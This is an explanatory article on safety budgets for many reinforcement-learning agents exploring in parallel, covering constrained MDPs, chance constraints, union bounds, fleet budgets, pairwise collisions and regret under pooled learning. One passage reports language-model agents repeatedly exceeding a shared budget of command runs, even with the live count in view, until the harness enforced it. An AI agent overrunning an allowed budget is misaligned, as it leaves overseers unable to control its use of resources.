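# Safety budgets for many agents exploring in parallel

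## What is a safety budget, and what does it mean for many agents to explore at once?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that brought more reward. Some trials cause harm or break rules, and a safety budget is the limit designers set in advance on how much of this they will allow.

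Most of the theory concerns a single agent, but much of the practice now involves many, either thousands of simulated copies gathering experience for one learner or fleets of robots, vehicles and software agents running the same program. Designers must then decide whose harm counts, over what period, and whether to limit average harm, limit the probability of harm, or prohibit it outright. These choices are easy to confuse even for one agent, so it helps to start with the single-agent case.

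### One car and three tyres

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car took commands 60 times a second, and delays in its actuators and in the cameras tracking it made its response hard to predict. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns the latest measurements into the next driving command. Exploration means trying actions with uncertain consequences in order to learn from them, such as passing closer to a tyre than before because that line may be quicker. Hitting a tyre is a constraint violation, an event the designers have forbidden. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the same sort of car and measured cost as the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so that a crash at speed counted for more than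 a light touch.

A crash in a simulator harms nobody. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 OpenAI report, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected that simulators would be too crude for many problems and that training would shift into the real world, where exploratory mistakes do damage. Both kinds of training are in use in 2026. The Zurich car kept learning on the real track. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot and a small drone entirely in simulation, then ran the finished policies on the hardware.

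The standard way to write a budget down is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. At every step the agent observes a state and takes an action, and the environment returns two numbers, a reward and a cost. Write J_r(π) for the total reward that policy π collects on average, and J_c(π) for the total cost it incurs on average. The problem is then

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ b,

where b is the budget. The average runs over everything random in an episode: the starting position, the noise in the car's response, and any randomness in the policy itself. Many versions also discount, multiplying each later cost by a factor γ slightly below one at every step. That changes what b means. With γ = 0.99, a cost of one at every step for ever adds up to only 100, and Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, accordingly require designers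 to state the limit on the same scale as the cost total.

A simpler scheme would drop the constraint and subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can know in advance which penalty will yield the safety they want. The agent learns to crash if the penalty is too low and may learn nothing if it is too high. Experiments by Mestres and colleagues support this objection. On a humanoid squatting task, ordinary training with a penalty matched their constrained method in safety and performance, but only at a well-chosen penalty weight, and the right weight varied a good deal from task to task.

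### An average, a probability, and a promise about the whole of learning

The CMDP limits only expected cost, so a single episode can exceed the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example. At each turn an agent can go left, which earns one point and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. Under an average limit of five units, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every turn. Its damage averages five units, but one episode in six does no damage and about one in three does more than five units. Under a hard limit of five, the best policy goes left exactly five times in every episode and earns the same average reward. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) similarly object in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that an expected total treats a rare severe event as equal to frequent mild ones.

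A chance constraint addresses a different quantity, the probability that an episode contains any violation at all. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the inequality that links it to expected cost:

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E(number of unsafe steps).

An episode with a violation has at least one unsafe step, so the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is at least as large as the probability of a violation. Keeping the expected count below 0.01 therefore also keeps that probability below 0.01. Limiting the probability does not limit the expected count in the same way. If a robot falls in one episode out of a hundred and then lies in a forbidden posture for 50 steps, the probability of a violation is 0.01, but the expected count is 0.5. An expected-count budget of one or more also doesn't usefully limit the probability,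 since every episode could contain a violation.

Mestres and colleagues used the safe direction of this inequality because training directly on a yes-or-no measure of whether an episode was free of violations tended to stall. Their drone policy makes about 1,000 decisions in a ten-second episode. To keep the chance of any violation to 5 per cent by this method, the drone must average no more than 0.05 unsafe steps per episode. This is stricter than the chance constraint itself when unsafe steps come in clusters.

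Both guarantees so far apply to one fixed policy, but a learner goes through hundreds of them. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) treats the need for every intermediate policy to be safe, as well as the last one, as the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general. Some guarantees therefore cover every step of learning with high probability. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode of the run.

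That sentence involves two kinds of chance, which readers often confuse. The δ covers the possibility that the real car falls outside the learned model, even allowing for the model's error bars. The guarantee itself limits only expected cost, so it can hold even if the car clips a tyre on one run, provided the policy's average cost stays under the limit. Vignola and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same form. Both groups leave limits on individual states, rather than totals, to future work.

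"Every step" can also mean every time step. The strictest formulations in the survey by Wachi and colleagues require the cost to stay below a threshold at each time step with probability one. Some hardware needs this guarantee. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot's torque limit, where exceeding the limit once can damage the machine beyond repair. A guarantee for every policy update is very different from one for every time step, and a paper's abstract does not always make clear which applies.

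A safety guarantee can also weaken over a long run. The guarantee in Mestres and colleagues holds with probability at least 1 − Kδ over K policy updates, and *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) has the same form, 1 − Tδ over T iterations. If δ is one in ten thousand, the guaranteed probability falls to 90 per cent after a thousand updates. A smaller δ offsets this and, in theory, requires few extra trials. The number of trial episodes each update needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so reducing δ from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred thousand adds at most about a fifth. However, the robot experiments did not meet the theorem's requirement on the number of trials, so the proof does not cover them, and their good safety record is evidence only of how the method performs in practice.

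### A budget that runs down

The agent that goes left exactly five times has to count. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, build the count into what the agent observes. They add one number, the safety state z, which starts at the budget d and falls as cost is incurred:

z₀ = d, and z at the next step = (z − cost) / γ.

With no discounting (γ = 1), this is just subtraction. If γ is below one, the division increases the remaining budget, because later costs count for less.

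Their illustration is a robot that must cross a hazardous area and pays one unit for each moment inside it. Two safe routes intersect partway. Give the robot a budget of five, and let the green route be expensive early and the blue route expensive late:

| | Green: cost | Green: z | Blue: cost | Blue: z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 5 | – | 5 |
| At the intersection | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| At the goal | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

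Either route alone stays just within the budget. But a robot that arrives by green and leaves by blue ends at 1 − 4 = −3, which is over budget. At the intersection its position is the same whichever way it came, so a policy cannot tell whether the blue exit would exceed the budget from position alone, but it can if it also observes z. A designer can use z for different guarantees, requiring its final value to be non-negative either on average or with probability one.

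A car can have budget left and still be heading for a tyre too fast to turn, so a safety budget also needs a forecast. Before each action, the method of Wendl and colleagues adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost a known cautious policy would incur if it took over afterwards. If the sum is below the budget, the exploring policy acts; otherwise the cautious policy takes over. With a budget of 5 and 2 already spent, an action with a forecast of 2.5 may proceed, but one with a forecast of 3.4 triggers the fallback. Over five repetitions on the real car, the learned behaviour earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy and always stayed within the cost limit.

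This approach requires someone to supply a cautious policy that is safe from the outset. Sootla and colleagues do not assume such a policy is available, and they concede that a learner without a model of its surroundings will almost certainly visit unsafe regions. They start with a very tight budget and loosen it towards the target as training proceeds, which reduced violations during training in their experiments.

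### Three ways of being many

"Exploring in parallel" covers arrangements with little in common as far as safety goes.

In simulation, many actors, each a copy of the policy, gather experience for one learner. Lim and Yoo study the case where a great many simulated environments each run for a short stretch before every update. A simulated collision does no damage, so the budget is a requirement on the policy that will eventually leave the simulator. Extra actors help to meet it because more samples give a better estimate of J_c. In Lim and Yoo's bound, the main error term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of environments, so using four times as many halves it.

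A fleet consists of separate machines in separate places, running the same policy or versions of it. Violations happen in the real world, and each extra machine is another place where one can happen. The machines need not affect one another physically, but they may still share resources. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) gives the example of vehicles that plan their routes independently but share a depot or a set of chargers. Pooling what the machines learn is a further design choice, and real learning fleets differ on it.

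Agents on a team share an environment, so each one's actions affect the others. Two drones can collide even if each follows a path that would be safe without the other. The cost therefore depends on the combination of their actions. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) models this with a single cost for the joint action of all the agents and one budget per episode for the whole group. Each agent still chooses its own action from its own observations.

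### Per-agent budgets and fleet budgets

A per-agent budget limits one agent's cost, or its probability of violation, over a stated period. A fleet budget limits the total cost, number of violations, or probability of violation for all the agents together over such a period. In CMDP terms, a per-agent budget requires J_c ≤ b for each agent, and a fleet budget requires the sum of all the agents' costs to stay below some B.

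When each agent has its own safety budget, the total allowed across the fleet grows with the number of agents. If a thousand delivery robots are each allowed one fall per hundred days on average, the fleet can fall ten times a day while every robot stays within its limit. If the operator, the insurer or the city intended a limit of one fall a day for the whole fleet, that is ten times the budget. A fleet can also stay well within its total budget while one badly placed robot accounts for nearly all the falls.

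Shared allowances fail in a second way, unrelated to averages, when agents check the same balance before either draws on it. If two agents each see ten units left and each use six, both pass the check, but together they exceed the balance. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) reports a similar failure in software, where a team of three language-model agents had 20 command runs to share. No single run was a mistake, yet the team exceeded the limit in all five trials. When the agents could see the live count, the team still exceeded it in four trials out of five. When the surrounding program kept the count and refused the twenty-first run, the team stayed within the limit in every trial. Five trials per arrangement is a small sample, but the difference between five overruns and none is hard to attribute to chance.

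Heng's other remedy is to split the fleet budget into per-agent quotas beforehand. The two kinds of budget agree if the quotas add up to no more than the fleet budget and every cost belongs to exactly one agent, because the fleet then stays within its budget whenever every agent stays within its quota. A thousand robots sharing one permitted fall a day would each get one fall in a thousand days, a tenth of what they had before.

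## How do the guarantees of single agents add up across a fleet?

Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery vehicles, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation on any given day. On average, a single vehicle would have a violation once every 27 years, while the fleet would have one every ten days.

### Counting violations across a fleet

Expected costs add, whatever the connection between the agents. If C_i is the cost that agent i incurs in a day, then

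E(C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N) = E(C₁) + E(C₂) + … + E(C_N).

This also works for probabilities, using a cost function that Kushwaha and colleagues describe. The cost is one when an agent enters a failure state and zero otherwise, so an agent's expected cost equals its probability of failure, as long as it can fail only once in the period. The expected number of violations across the thousand vehicles is therefore 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 a day, or three a month.

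Fleets that average 0.1 violations a day can have very different histories. If the vehicles fail separately, the company sees a violation every ten days or so. If the only danger is a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes every vehicle fail together, the company goes 27 years on average without a violation and then sees 1,000 in a day.

The chance of at least one violation does depend on how the agents are connected. If they are independent, each gets through the day safely with probability 1 − p, and all N do so with probability (1 − p)^N. Hence

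P(at least one violation) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

For the thousand vehicles, the chance is 9.5 per cent on a given day. Over 30 days, or 30,000 vehicle-days, it rises to about 95 per cent.

Without independence there is still an upper limit, the union bound, also called Boole's inequality:

P(at least one violation) ≤ Np.

This is the inequality that linked unsafe steps to unsafe episodes for a single agent, with vehicles in place of steps. With p at 1 in 10,000, the two formulas compare as follows:

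| Vehicles | Expected violations a day | Chance of at least one, if independent | Union bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.995% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 100% |

The union bound is almost exact while the expected count is well below one, but it becomes useless once the count reaches one, as it does for the thousand vehicles after ten days.

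The chance of at least one violation ranges from p, when all the vehicles always fail together, to Np, when no two ever fail on the same day. Budgeting for this chance alone can mislead, because the fleet that loses all its vehicles at once has a daily chance of only 0.01 per cent, about a thousandth of the figure for the fleet that loses them one at a time.

The chance that a guarantee fails adds up in the same way. The guarantee that Wendl and colleagues prove for their race car holds with probability 1 − δ, where δ allows for the learned model being wrong. If a thousand cars each learned a separate model with δ at 1 per cent, up to ten of them, on average, would have a void guarantee. If all thousand shared one model, there would be a 1 per cent chance that every car's guarantee was void at once.

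### Running the sum backwards

Designers usually start with a limit δ on the probability of any violation in the fleet and need to work out how safe each agent must be. By the union bound, capping each of the N agents' violation probability at δ/N is enough. Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, apply this reasoning to the successive constraints along one planned path, and it also applies directly to separate vehicles. The caps can differ between agents as long as they sum to at most δ.

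If the agents are independent, each can be allowed slightly more risk than under the union bound. *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2023) gives the exact share as 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N), where δ is the total risk allowed, for a robot that predicts a region for each of N people and must keep the risk of anyone leaving their region within δ. The proof assumes that people react only to what they have already observed, so that their next moves are independent given the past. With δ at 1 per cent and 100 agents, the formula allows each a risk of 1.005 in 10,000, while the union bound allows 1 in 10,000. That increase of half a per cent is too small to justify assuming independence, which a shared hazard such as a patch of black ice could violate.

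With an equal split, the union bound is less conservative across vehicles in different places than across successive time steps in one forecast. A forecast that is wrong at one step is usually still wrong at the next, so the bound counts a single error many times. Errors overlap less between vehicles in different places. The survey *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) calls the results of an equal split very conservative, but it refers to a split over time steps.

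With a share of δ/N, each vehicle in a fleet of a thousand must be a thousand times less likely to fail than a lone vehicle under the same limit. How severe this is in practice depends on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how quickly large errors become rare.

Take a vehicle that must keep clear of a kerb, and suppose its sideways position error is Gaussian (the familiar bell curve) with standard deviation σ. To keep its risk below δ/N, it must aim to stay at a distance of

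σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ/N),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Barbosa and Löfberg use this same expression for each of their constraints. The third column of the next table gives the margin for δ = 0.01. The last column gives the margin when the designer knows only the mean and variance of the error and must allow for the worst distribution that fits them, using a result called Cantelli's inequality.

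| Vehicles | Risk allowed to each | Margin if Gaussian | Margin if only mean and variance are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 2.33σ | 9.9σ |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.09σ | 32σ |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.72σ | 100σ |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 4.26σ | 316σ |

If σ is 10 centimetres, a lone vehicle stays 23 centimetres from the kerb, and each vehicle in a fleet of a thousand stays 43 centimetres away. The margin grows by only 20 centimetres because Gaussian tails thin out so fast that about half a standard deviation more makes a violation ten times rarer. In the last column, the margin grows with the square root of the fleet size, so a fleet of a thousand would have to stay 32 metres from the kerb, which is more than the width of most streets.

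A driving example shows how much a guarantee can depend on whether we assume Gaussian noise or only a known variance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), the prediction for another car has a standard deviation of 5 metres. The driver's deliberate control accounts for 4 metres of this and noise for the other 3, since the squares add. The safety margin is 15 metres, and the driver, who also wants to avoid a crash, can correct by another 8. The noise is therefore dangerous only if it exceeds about 23 metres, or 7.6 times its standard deviation. Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only the variance, limits the chance of this to about 0.9 per cent after the paper halves the bound because only errors in one direction are dangerous. (The halving is valid if the errors are symmetric, but not in general.) If the noise were Gaussian, the chance would be below one in ten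 trillion. Over a thousand such encounters, the Chebyshev bounds sum to more than eight, which guarantees nothing because a probability can never exceed one, while the Gaussian total is still negligible.

Barbosa and Löfberg object that Cantelli–Chebyshev margins are needlessly large when disturbances are Gaussian. That is true, but the Gaussian assumption is hard to justify. A position sensor may be off by only a few centimetres nearly all the time and occasionally lose track altogether, and each agent's share of the fleet's risk budget is small enough for those rare losses to matter.

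Data could settle the shape of the tail, but it takes a great deal of it. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, use conformal prediction, a way of setting error bounds from past runs without assuming any particular distribution. They run n missions, record an error for each, and take one of the largest as the bound. Suppose the bound may fail in at most a fraction α of future missions, and the designer accepts a probability β that the calibration runs were misleading. Then n must be large enough that

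(1 − α)^n ≤ β.

The chance that n independent missions all miss the worst fraction α of cases is (1 − α)^n. Keeping that chance below 5 per cent takes 299 missions for a failure rate of 1 in 100, and about 300,000 for a rate of 1 in 100,000, which is the rate each vehicle needs if a fleet of a thousand is to stay within 1 in 100 overall. Going from one vehicle to a thousand therefore multiplies the Gaussian margin by 1.8 and the data needed to check it by a thousand. Designers who use the Gaussian formula with a few hundred runs are extrapolating to errors that did not occur in any of those runs.

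A fleet can gather data quickly, though not always as quickly as its size suggests. Cherenson and Panagou count missions because robots on the same mission influence one another, so five robots on 300 shared missions give 300 data points, not 1,500. A thousand vehicles on unconnected routes could collect 300,000 vehicle-days of data in ten months if the days were independent and the policy stayed fixed, but a learning fleet changes its policy all the time. Cherenson and Panagou face a similar problem because a new safety margin alters how the robots move and therefore the errors they make. They widen the bound by an amount proportional to the size of the change, which requires knowing how sensitive the errors are to that change.

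### The sum, the average and the worst agent

A fleet budget can limit the total of the agents' costs, their average, or the cost of the worst agent. With J_i for the expected cost of agent i, the constraints are:

- sum: J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N ≤ B
- average: (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N)/N ≤ b
- worst agent: J_i ≤ b for every i

For a fixed fleet of N vehicles, a limit of B on the sum is equivalent to a limit of b on the average when B = Nb. If the company buys more vehicles, keeping the same limit on the sum requires the average vehicle to become safer with every purchase, while keeping the same limit on the average does not.

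A limit on the worst agent also limits the average, but a limit on the average still allows one agent to be far worse than the rest. Suppose a thousand warehouse robots are allowed an average of 0.01 falls per robot per day. If 999 of them each fall once every thousand days and the last one falls nine times a day, the average is 0.009999, which is within budget.

An average limit can arise unintentionally. *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) defines a constrained parallel MDP, in which N workers gather experience for one central controller. The constraint as written applies to each worker separately. In the algorithm, however, the controller sends out the current policy, and each worker runs it and returns estimates of reward, cost and their gradients. The controller averages these before computing the next policy, so it compares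 the average cost with the limit.

Averaging costs across workers is harmless under the assumptions Yu and colleagues make. All workers share the same dynamics, and their reward and cost functions agree in expectation, so the average estimates each worker's own expected cost with less noise. A designer can ensure this in a simulator, but vehicles on the road differ in things like brake wear and the steepness of their routes. If the expected cost of one vehicle in a thousand rises by one unit, the average used by the controller rises by only 0.001, which sampling noise can easily hide. Yu and colleagues also state that their algorithm does not guarantee safe exploration during training, so even the limit on average cost is only a target for the policy it eventually reaches.

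Limits on the sum are natural when agents draw on something shared, such as money or electrical power, but a plan can meet such a limit in expectation and still often exceed it. In *Bounding the Probability of Resource Constraint Violations in Multi-Agent MDPs*, de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues (2017) planned advertising for 1,000 simulated customers, each modelled as an agent, under one spending limit. Plans that met the limit in expectation overspent about half the time. This is to be expected, because a planner maximising reward pushes expected spending up to the limit, and actual spending then lands on either side of it.

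Their remedy is to plan for a lower limit. If the agents act independently and each uses at most one unit, Hoeffding's inequality (a general bound on how far a sum strays from its mean) shows that a reduction of

√(N ln(1/α) / 2)

keeps the chance of overspending below α. For α = 5 per cent this comes to 12 units with 100 agents and 39 units with 1,000. The reserve per agent falls from 0.12 units to 0.04, because independent fluctuations partly cancel. A limit on the total thus becomes relatively easier to keep as the fleet grows, whereas the chance that some agent somewhere fails only goes up. The cancelling depends entirely on independence.

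Hoeffding's inequality gives loose bounds for rare events. For the thousand delivery vehicles, it would set a reserve of 39 violations a day, when the fleet expects 0.1. Calculating the probability directly works far better here. If the vehicles are independent, the chance of more than two violations in a day is about 1 in 6,500. De Nijs and colleagues found the inequality too cautious in their experiments, so they simulated each plan, counted the overruns and loosened the limit step by step until the overrun rate matched the tolerance. In a task where rovers shared tools, this method cut violations a hundredfold with no significant loss of expected value.

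Whether an occasional overrun matters depends on the harm it causes. In *Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes*, de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues (2021) call a constraint soft if it only has to hold in expectation. A soft limit may be enough for a power cable, which warms up when it carries too much current for a few minutes and then cools down again. But a collision can do permanent harm, which a low average over many days does not undo. They also distinguish limits that apply at every instant from budgets over a whole period, since a street of electric cars can use a modest amount of energy in a day and still overload the cable at seven in the evening.

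A designer can limit the worst agent directly by building the requirement into the quantity being measured. Cherenson and Panagou let the user state how many robots may break their individual error bounds on a mission. If one out of five may, they calibrate on the second largest of the five errors, and if none may, on the largest. This gives a guarantee for the team without a union bound over robots or an assumption that robots on a mission are independent. However, allowing one failure in five leaves individual robots less protected, because the same robot could fail on every mission.

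Separate limits for every agent can also slow learning. Kushwaha and colleagues describe MACPO, a method in which agents with their own cost limits update their policies in turn. Its proof gives an upper bound on the increase in one agent's cost, and this bound includes a term for how much each agent's policy changes, so it grows as agents are added. To stay within the limits, each agent in a larger team must change its policy less per round, roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the team if the allowance is split evenly.

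### Constraints that belong to pairs

All of this arithmetic assumes that each violation involves only one agent, as a fall does. A collision between two agents involves both, so Kushwaha and colleagues point out that its cost does not split into a separate cost for each agent.

N agents form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 vehicles form 45 pairs and 1,000 form 499,500. Suppose each pair in a crowded district has a one in a million chance of colliding on a given day. A fleet of 1,000 would average about 0.5 collisions a day, and a fleet of 2,000 about 2. Doubling the fleet quadruples the expected collisions and doubles each vehicle's own daily risk, from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. A vehicle can therefore exceed its per-agent budget because the company added other vehicles.

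The union bound still applies, but to pairs of agents instead of single agents. Splitting δ = 0.01 equally over 499,500 pairs allows each pair a failure probability of about 2 in 100 million. If the error in the distance between two vehicles is Gaussian, the margin is 5.49 standard deviations, compared with 4.26 when a thousand vehicles are treated separately. The margin again grows only modestly because Gaussian tails are thin, and with fat tails it would be impractically large.

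The square law is a worst case for fleets that spread out. If the company expands into new districts at the same vehicle density, each vehicle meets about as many others as before. A thousand vehicles with ten neighbours each make only 5,000 relevant pairs, and that number grows in proportion to the fleet. How many agents share a space therefore matters more than how many the company owns.

Collisions also make per-agent totals hard to add up. If both vehicles record a collision in full, the sum is twice the real number. Recording half for each vehicle fixes the total but may teach them the wrong behaviour. *SafeDiSTL* gives the example of three warehouse robots carrying a large load towards an obstacle. One needs to push sideways while the other two keep moving forward. If all three receive the same penalty when the load hits the obstacle, their corrections conflict and they get stuck. The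 method instead calculates how strongly each robot's action affected the violation and divides the penalty accordingly, so the shares still add up to the full penalty. In simulated transport tasks, its rate of safe, successful runs was 1.6 to 5.1 times that of other constrained methods. However, the shares measure only the strength of each robot's influence, not its direction, so a robot that pushed hard to avoid the obstacle can receive as large a share as one that pushed hard towards it.

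Sometimes no set of actions satisfies the safety constraints for every pair of agents. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues, 2021) describes three simulated agents that had to move to separate targets without colliding. Each agent could collide with two others, which made six constraints, or three without duplicates. Before every step, a safety layer tried to adjust the policies' proposed actions as little as possible to meet all the constraints. An earlier version of this layer for single agents assumed that only one constraint was active at a time, so a safe correction always existed. An agent with a neighbour approaching from each side may have no safe correction, because moving away from one means moving towards the other, and its acceleration is limited.

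They solved this by letting the layer break a constraint, at a heavy penalty, when it had no alternative. With safe starting positions and no disturbances, there were no collisions with either the strict layer or the softened one, during or after training. The softened layer also kept violations very rare when the experimenters added random disturbances or started the agents in unsafe positions, but it doesn't guarantee that there will be none. The experiments also used only three agents, which form three pairs, far fewer than the 499,500 pairs in a fleet of 1,000.

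## Do violations during learning multiply with the number of agents?

The calculations so far used a fixed daily chance of a violation for each vehicle, which suits a policy that has finished learning. A learner's chance should fall with experience, and a fleet gathers experience faster by pooling it. In theory, the fleet's total violations then grow with the square root of the number of agents instead of in proportion to it. This does not apply to the first few rounds, when no agent has results to share, and those rounds can use up most of a safety budget.

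### From one learner to many

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) studied a single learner whose only information about danger was a signal each time it failed. Alongside the policy, they trained a safety critic, a network that estimates how likely an action is to end in failure, and biased its estimates upwards to make the learner more cautious. Before each step, the learner drew up to 100 candidate actions from the policy and took the one with the lowest estimated risk.

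The theorem on total failures requires the permitted probability of failure to shrink during training in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of samples so far. Total failures after T samples then grow no faster than √(|S||A|T), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of possible states and actions, so the bound doubles when the number of samples quadruples. Much of this slow growth comes from the schedule itself, since 1/√t summed over T samples is about 2√T. If the permitted probability stayed fixed, total failures could grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

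The main experiments, on simulated robots, used a fixed limit of 3 per cent, so they do not test the √T rate. Even with the limit at zero, there were quite a few failures because the critic was inaccurate early in training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that a learner that can learn about failure only by failing cannot avoid it altogether.

If N robots each run this learner and never exchange data, each has to make its own mistakes, so total violations grow as N√T. If the robots pool their data, and every robot's data is as useful to the others as their own, the fleet resembles one learner with NT samples. Total violations then grow as √(NT), which is smaller by a factor of √N. A pooled fleet of 100 would have a tenth of the violations of 100 isolated robots, but still ten times as many as a single robot. With pooling, a per-agent budget gets easier to keep as the fleet grows, while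 a fixed budget for the whole fleet gets harder.

The pooled rate comes from theorems about regret, the total reward lost while learning compared with acting optimally from the start. Most of them concern bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action, sees only that action's reward, and does not affect what happens next. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Linear Bandits with Safety Constraints* (Amani and Thrampoulidis, 2020) compares two extremes for N agents facing the same problem. Leaving out logarithms, total regret grows as N√T if the agents never communicate and as √(NT) if every agent immediately sees every result. The theorem about failures covers only one learner, so applying √(NT) to a fleet's violations is an inference from two results.

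### Acting before any result is back

Pooling cannot help with results that do not exist yet. Chan, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelizing Contextual Bandits*, consider P agents that all choose an action at the same moment, see all P results, and then choose again, for T rounds. Their bound on total regret is

Õ(Pκ + √(d_eff · d · TP)),

where the tilde means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithms.

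The second term is the regret of a single agent that takes all TP actions one after another and learns from each. The effective dimension d_eff is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which the results of earlier actions never determine the result of the next. If reward is a weighted sum of the d features that describe an action, d_eff is about d, and the term becomes d√(TP).

The first term is the extra start-up loss that arises because agents acting at the same moment cannot learn from one another's results. The factor κ depends on how varied the agents' situations are. For weighted-sum rewards, it reflects the number of rounds in which one batch of P actions more than doubles the fleet's data about some combination of features. In any other round, the fleet's estimates were nearly as good before the batch as after it, so acting together added little loss compared with taking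 turns. The proof assumes that every agent loses as much as it can in a doubling round, which is why P multiplies κ. Doubling rounds are limited in number because each needs far more data than the one before. With ten features and standard settings, 100 agents can have at most 167 doubling rounds in 10,000 rounds.

Suppose 100 delivery robots encounter a new kind of metal ramp when it is wet, and their shared policy overestimates its grip. If the robots arrive one at a time, the first will fall and the rest can avoid the ramp. If all 100 arrive within the same minute, all can fall, because each has to decide whether to cross before data from the first fall reaches it.

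The number of start-up violations depends on how long the fleet runs. In the next table, every constant is one, κ is 5, and one unit of regret counts as one violation.

| 100 agents | 25 rounds | 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated, N√T | 500 | 10,000 |
| Pooled, √(NT) | 50 | 1,000 |
| Start-up term, Nκ | 500 | 500 |
| Pooled, with start-up term | 550 | 1,500 |

Pooling prevents most of the violations over 10,000 rounds, even with the start-up term included. Over 25 rounds, the start-up term is ten times the other term and cancels the apparent gain from pooling. The two terms are equal at Pκ² rounds, which is 2,500 here.

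A short-lived fleet does not do better without sharing, because sharing neither causes nor prevents the start-up violations. Setting P = 1 in the formula still leaves a start-up term of κ for each isolated learner, which adds 500 to both figures in the first row.

Chan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid some regret proportional to P when the agents' situations are the worst possible, even if the results contain no noise. Their lower bound contains P√d and their upper bound contains Pd, and they leave the gap open.

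In practice, P is the number of choices the fleet makes before it can use any of the results, which may be far more than the number of machines. If 100 robots each climb ten ramps a day and upload their data at night, P is 1,000. Uploading more often would reduce P with the same number of robots. In protein engineering, a laboratory may test a million sequences at once and wait months for the results. Such a project runs for only a few rounds, so the start-up term dominates.

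The square-root saving also depends on using a model that can fit the true rewards. If the true rewards differ from the best available model by up to ε, the bound gains a term of about ε√d · TP, which grows in proportion to both agents and rounds. Leaving out √d, an error of 0.01 over a million actions adds 10,000, as much as the isolated fleet's total in the table. More data from the same fleet does not reduce this error. Pooling also requires accurate shared records, since one robot's faulty data reaches every other robot.

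Actual losses can be well below these worst-case bounds. In one test, Chan and colleagues searched 21,263 known materials for the best superconductor, using noisy simulated measurements. They kept the total number of measurements fixed and varied how many ran at once. Thompson sampling, which gives each agent its own randomly drawn but plausible model, did almost as well with 30 measurements at a time as with one. A poor choice in this test only wasted a measurement.

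### When lost reward measures harm

A bound on regret limits violations if every violation reduces reward enough. Suppose that for any action, the expected loss compared with the best action is at least c times the action's probability of causing a fall. The expected number of falls is then at most the regret divided by c. With a regret of 1,500, the expected number of falls is at most 1,500 if c is 1 and 15,000 if c is 0.1.

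This condition fails if the best policy itself has accidents. If the most profitable way to deliver parcels leads to one fall in 10,000 trips, then 100 robots making 10,000 trips each will fall about 100 times even with zero regret. The number of falls grows in proportion to the number of robots and the number of trips each makes, however well the fleet shares its data. The condition also fails if breaking the rules increases reward, as when a robot saves time by cutting through a crowd. A learner with low regret would then learn to keep taking the shortcut.

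Regret can also be high without any violations. A robot that stays in the depot all day harms nobody, but it misses the reward it could have earned. To limit violations, designers therefore have to count them directly, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues do, or forbid them and accept a lower reward.

Severity matters most at the start of learning. In Chan and colleagues' general theorem, the start-up term is proportional to the largest possible reward or loss from a single action. If a collision is a thousand times worse than a late parcel, and the robots might cause a collision before they have any data, the start-up term is a thousand times larger than it would be if a late parcel were the worst outcome.

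### Fleets that stay within the limit while learning

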